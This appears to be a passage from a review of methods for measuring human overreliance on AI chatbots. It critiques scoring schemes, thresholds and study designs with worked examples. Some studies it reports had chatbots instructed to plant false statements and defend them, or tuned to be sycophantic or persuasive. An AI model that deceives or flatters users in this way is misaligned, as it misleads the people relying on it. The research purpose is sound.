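Another proposal is to score each part of an answer separately. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* by planting errors. Their 77 participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4 to summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers instructed the chatbot to include 11 false statements about the article and 20 about the trip, and to defend them if challenged. One false statement was that sneezing flushes out "cells", where the article said particles.

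overreliance score = planted errors in the final text ÷ all planted errors

The score depends on how much people write. If one participant pastes two of the chatbot's sentences without reading them, and each contains an error, the score is 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18. If another covers all 11 points and corrects six of them, the score is 5 ÷ 11, or 0.45, so the more careful participant appears to overrely more. Dividing instead by the number of errors in the material each participant used would give 1.00 for the careless participant and 0.45 for the careful one.

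The score also doesn't count correct statements that people rejected, so someone who never opened the chatbot would get a perfect 0. That was unlikely here, because participants had to use the chatbot or risk a pay cut. The experiment therefore measures how well people catch errors more than how willing they are to rely on the chatbot.

In a third task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. Liu and colleagues rescaled the difference in ranking error so that the participant who improved most with the chatbot got 0 and the one who worsened most got 1. If the changes ranged from 10 points better to 40 points worse, someone who did equally well both times would score 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. The same change in error could get a different score in a group with different extremes.

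The researchers also logged clicks, scrolling and typing to look for signs of overreliance that don't require an answer key. In the trip task, people who kept many errors typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute and edited little. People who kept few errors copied and pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes revised what they had pasted, and tended to read the task carefully before starting. Frequent pasting and light editing are plausible warning signs, but copying is how the errors got into the text. When the AI is accurate, copying does no harm, and the same behavior might simply reflect efficient use.

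### Following the conversation

Ibrahim and colleagues also want researchers to track influence from turn to turn. Asking people for their opinion after every message is one way to do this, but it interrupts the conversation and may make them think harder than usual. *ChatBench* (2025) uses the transcripts instead. A language model reads each conversation and records whether the AI's first and last answers were right and whether the user chose a different answer from the one the AI recommended.

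Recording the chatbot's first and last answers is useful because the employee and the chatbot can each influence the other. If the employee objects and the chatbot changes its answer to agree, the employee's decision will match the chatbot's last answer. An agreement rate based on that answer would count the match as reliance, even though the employee persuaded the chatbot.

Users in ChatBench were much more likely to correct Llama-3.1-8b than GPT-4o, two older models. This doesn't show that they were more sceptical of Llama, because people have more to correct when a model makes more mistakes. The number of corrections per wrong AI answer would be a fairer comparison. The question used to code the conversations also seems to count any departure from the AI's recommendation as a correction, including a change from a right answer to a wrong one.

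Experiments can also measure whether people check what a chatbot tells them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, records how many web pages participants visit before they answer, along with their accuracy and how often they agree with the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance with little checking may indicate overreliance even when other measures look fine. But it makes sense to skip a check when the likely benefit doesn't justify the time and effort, as the formula for checking in the previous section implies. Asking the chatbot is a weak check. In the ranking task, Liu and colleagues identified a small group who hesitated, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its wrong answer.

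### Judging reliance by its outcome

For tasks with no answer key, Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance by whether people achieve what they wanted, if necessary by checking days or weeks later. Reliance would be appropriate if the person relied on the chatbot and succeeded, and overreliance if they relied on it and failed. Underreliance would mean that the person failed without the chatbot and could have succeeded only by relying on it.

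This definition can count bad luck as overreliance. Suppose a chatbot recommends a route to the airport that gets people there on time 90% of the time, while the route they would have chosen themselves works 70% of the time. If 100 people follow the advice, about ten will miss their flight, and those ten will count as having overrelied, even though all 100 made the same sensible choice with the same information. Fok and Weld identified this problem with the outcome standard. It is worse here because there is no answer key to show whether the advice was right, and an outcome that arrives weeks later also depends on what else happened in the meantime.

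Under this definition, a failure counts as underreliance only if relying on the chatbot would have prevented it, but it can count as overreliance even if the person would have failed without relying on the chatbot. If the delays on the two routes are unrelated, about three of the ten people who missed their flight would have missed it on their own route too.

The same thing happens in the 100-trial example if "relying" means giving the AI's answer. Under this definition, 70 trials are appropriate reliance, 16 are overreliance and ten are underreliance. The other four trials, in which the person kept a right answer against wrong advice, don't fit any category. In ten of the 16 overreliance trials, the person was wrong from the start. If overreliance also required that the person would have succeeded without the AI, the 16 would fall to six, but outside the laboratory nobody knows what the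 person would have done alone.

Researchers can compare randomly assigned groups with and without the chatbot instead of judging individuals, as some do for advice. In the airport example, 90% of people with the chatbot would succeed, compared with 70% of those without it. This would show that using the chatbot was a good idea on average, but it would not identify who relied on it too much.

### Applying the older measures to chatbots

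The older measures still work if researchers simplify the conversation. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, showed 400 people written advice from GPT-4o but didn't let them reply to it. Each participant answered two multiple-choice questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered before and after seeing the advice, which was randomly either good or bad.

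On the LSAT questions, accuracy rose from 36% to 46% with the advice. Bo and colleagues calculated scores like RAIR and RSR, but they counted keeping a wrong answer as a success if the AI suggested a different wrong answer, because switching would not have helped. This difference matters when a question has five options. Since participants were usually wrong at first, many of the "successes" in their RSR must have been wrong answers.

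In the jar task, the researchers counted advice as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate. They also had to decide how far an estimate must move towards the advice to count as reliance. Reliance occurred in 80% of trials if any move counted, 61% if the estimate had to move more than halfway, and 33% if it had to move almost the whole way. This threshold also affects comparisons between groups, here between people who saw ordinary advice and people who saw the same reasoning but had to work out the final number themselves.

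| Move that counts as reliance | RAIR, ordinary advice | RAIR, number removed | RSR, ordinary advice | RSR, number removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| More than halfway | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Almost all the way | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

If any move toward the advice counts as reliance, removing the number made people much better at resisting bad advice. If only an almost complete move counts, removing the number didn't change how well people resisted bad advice and only reduced their use of good advice. Reporting the weights themselves, as earlier studies of numerical advice did, avoids the need for a cut-off.

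A third group saw a reminder to verify the information. On the LSAT questions, the reminder seemed to help people follow good advice (RAIR rose from 0.66 to 0.71) and reject bad advice (RSR rose from 0.44 to 0.56). Bo and colleagues measure the two together by dividing the switch rate for good advice by the rate for bad advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). It didn't rise significantly on the jar task. The same analysis included 36 comparisons between groups, so a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence, and the reminder may not have worked on either task.

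Bo and colleagues also paid a bonus for right answers before and after the advice. They point out that participants could improve their chances of earning at least one bonus by giving two different answers. Some people may therefore have switched without being convinced.

#### Before and after a real conversation

In other experiments, people give their opinions before and after talking to a chatbot. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), participants rated their confidence in a series of statements, used one of two chatbots, then rated the statements again. One chatbot was more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. More wrong beliefs became neutral or correct among participants who used the less sycophantic one. Rating many statements captures partial influence that a single decision would miss. But the reported test appears to treat 576 ratings as independent, although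 each person gave many of them, so the difference is less certain than a p-value of 0.005 would normally indicate.

*Personalized to Persuade*, introduced in the section on switch rates, used a decision without a right answer. The 407 participants read that experts wanted to set money aside for the risks of a flood barrier, and about 70% approved. They then chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts. Afterwards, 54–60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it, while 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. Every group used the assistant, so some participants may have changed their minds without its influence, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a one-sided shift.

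The same participants also rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. Making the assistant warmer, or having it refer to the user's background, reduced the drop in confidence by about 7 points, but neither detectably changed decisions. The paper concludes that opinions and behaviour have different causes. A simpler explanation is that a yes-or-no decision is an insensitive measure, because a few points of confidence are rarely enough to change it.

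### Do laboratory scores carry over?

Around 2020, researchers often tested AI explanations by asking people to predict what the AI would answer, assuming that people who understood an AI would also use it well. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) was an early warning that such tests can mislead. It compared the prediction task with a real decision, using 24 photographs of meals. One group of 183 people predicted whether the AI would say that a meal exceeded a certain fat content. Another 102 people made that judgement themselves, some with the AI's advice and explanations, some with advice alone and some with no advice. The simulated AI explained its answers with either photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

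In the prediction task, both explanations led to the same accuracy, and 62% of participants preferred the similar meals. In the decision task, 63% preferred the ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, people decided correctly 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% of the time with the ingredients. The prediction task therefore did not reveal a large difference in how well people resisted bad advice, and a survey of their preferences would not have revealed it either.

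Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it when making a decision. In a small follow-up that supports this, 11 people made the same decisions while describing their thoughts aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Asking people to explain themselves can evidently change the behaviour that researchers want to observe. The two main experiments compare laboratory tasks done online by paid volunteers, so they don't show what people do at work.

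#### Is overreliance a stable trait?

If some people consistently overrely on AI, a short test could identify them, and an AI could adapt its help. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tried this with 147 people who played doctors treating as many alien patients as they could in 20 minutes. Each patient was a logic puzzle. During the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle was a probe with a deliberately wrong recommendation. The researchers labelled participants "overreliers" if they were in the half that most often accepted poor recommendations. From responses to just two probes, which took about six minutes to reach, they could classify 92% of participants correctly, compared with 50% by guessing.

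That figure is less impressive than it looks. The paper's introduction describes it as a prediction of later behaviour, but the classification is based on the first half of the session, which includes the probes. Judging by the pace Swaroop and colleagues report, each person's rate was probably based on fewer than ten poor recommendations, two of which were the probes used to predict it. Predicting how often people followed wrong advice in the second half would have been a better test.

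In a second experiment with 526 people, the AI adapted its help after two probes and stopped giving overreliers recommendations when it was uncertain. The overreliers' accuracy was then 3 percentage points above the AI's, compared with 3 to 10 points below it under three other policies. But the researchers had made the AI uncertain exactly when it was wrong, so adapting its help removed all the wrong advice, which a real AI can't do. The other participants did no better with adapted help, and there was no significant improvement across the whole group.

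The results also suggest that overreliance depends on experience. People who were not classed as overreliers went on to follow 18% of wrong recommendations if the type of help had varied at random, but 41% if the AI had adapted its help early on. In the first experiment, everyone started with ten minutes of randomly mixed types of help, and comparable participants then followed 22% of wrong recommendations whatever type of help came next. Swaroop and colleagues doubt that overreliance is a stable trait, and personality questionnaires predicted it inconsistently in their two experiments.

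In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted the AI's help to people's current trust. Participants answered 30 questions, learned after each whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. After reporting high trust, medical doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% at lower trust. After reporting low trust, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. This suggests that reliance rises and falls within a session, although part of the pattern could come from some doctors being more trusting than others throughout, because the analysis pools everyone's answers.

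Giving people reasons to believe the AI when their trust was low, and reasons to doubt it when their trust was high, reduced both under-reliance and over-reliance. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from behaviour alone, so an AI that adapts in this way would have to keep asking users how much they trust it.

#### Do different measures agree?

Few experiments seem to test whether a person who relies heavily on AI by one measure also does so by another. Several calculate more than one score for the same people. *More Isn't Always Better*, for example, reports RAIR and RSR alongside more general measures of reliance, all from the same 50 predictions. Scores from the same trials are bound to be related, so they can't show whether someone who switches often would also delegate often. The quiz tournament by Gor and colleagues recorded both delegation and advice-taking, but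 it measured teams and used different kinds of question for each. Bo and colleagues gave everyone two tasks, but each had only two questions, too few to compare individuals reliably.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) comes closer to the necessary design. It asks the same people which of three advisors they would consult, which they would let draft a message and which they would let act for them. These choices are hypothetical, so researchers would still have to compare them with what people actually do.

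Such comparisons need many trials per person. Suppose people switch to the AI's answer in 50% of disagreements on average, and their true rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, or a variance of 0.04. If two tests measure exactly the same tendency with *n* disagreements each, the expected correlation between the scores is:

0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.21 ÷ *n*)

The second term in the brackets is the variance due to chance. The correlation is only 0.43 with four disagreements per test, but rises to 0.88 with 40. A researcher who found a weak correlation between two short tests might wrongly conclude that the tests measure different things.

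#### Reliance at work

Even if the measures agreed with one another, they might not predict what people do in their jobs. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants. The clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed involved professionals, but most of the AI systems were simulated. Participants in experiments also know that researchers are watching, and they rarely face the consequences of their decisions or work with the same AI for months.

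Reports of accidents provide some evidence from real use. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models read 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and counted a case as overreliance only if all three agreed. The number of such cases has grown with the use of AI, and they have remained a substantial share of the reports. But the database includes only harms that someone reported, and nobody knows how many times people relied on AI without incident, so the database can't provide a rate. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about overreliance on language models in practice, and blame this partly on the lack of good measures.

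Probe questions could help measure reliance outside the laboratory. Swaroop and colleagues note that airport baggage screening already uses such tests to keep staff alert. A bank could add old loan applications with known outcomes to an employee's normal work and attach a wrong recommendation to some of them. If the employee had assessed similar applications without advice, the bank could estimate how often wrong recommendations changed a decision and compare that rate with the employee's score in a laboratory test. The bank would have to make sure nobody acted on the test cases, and employees who knew about the probes might become more careful than usual.
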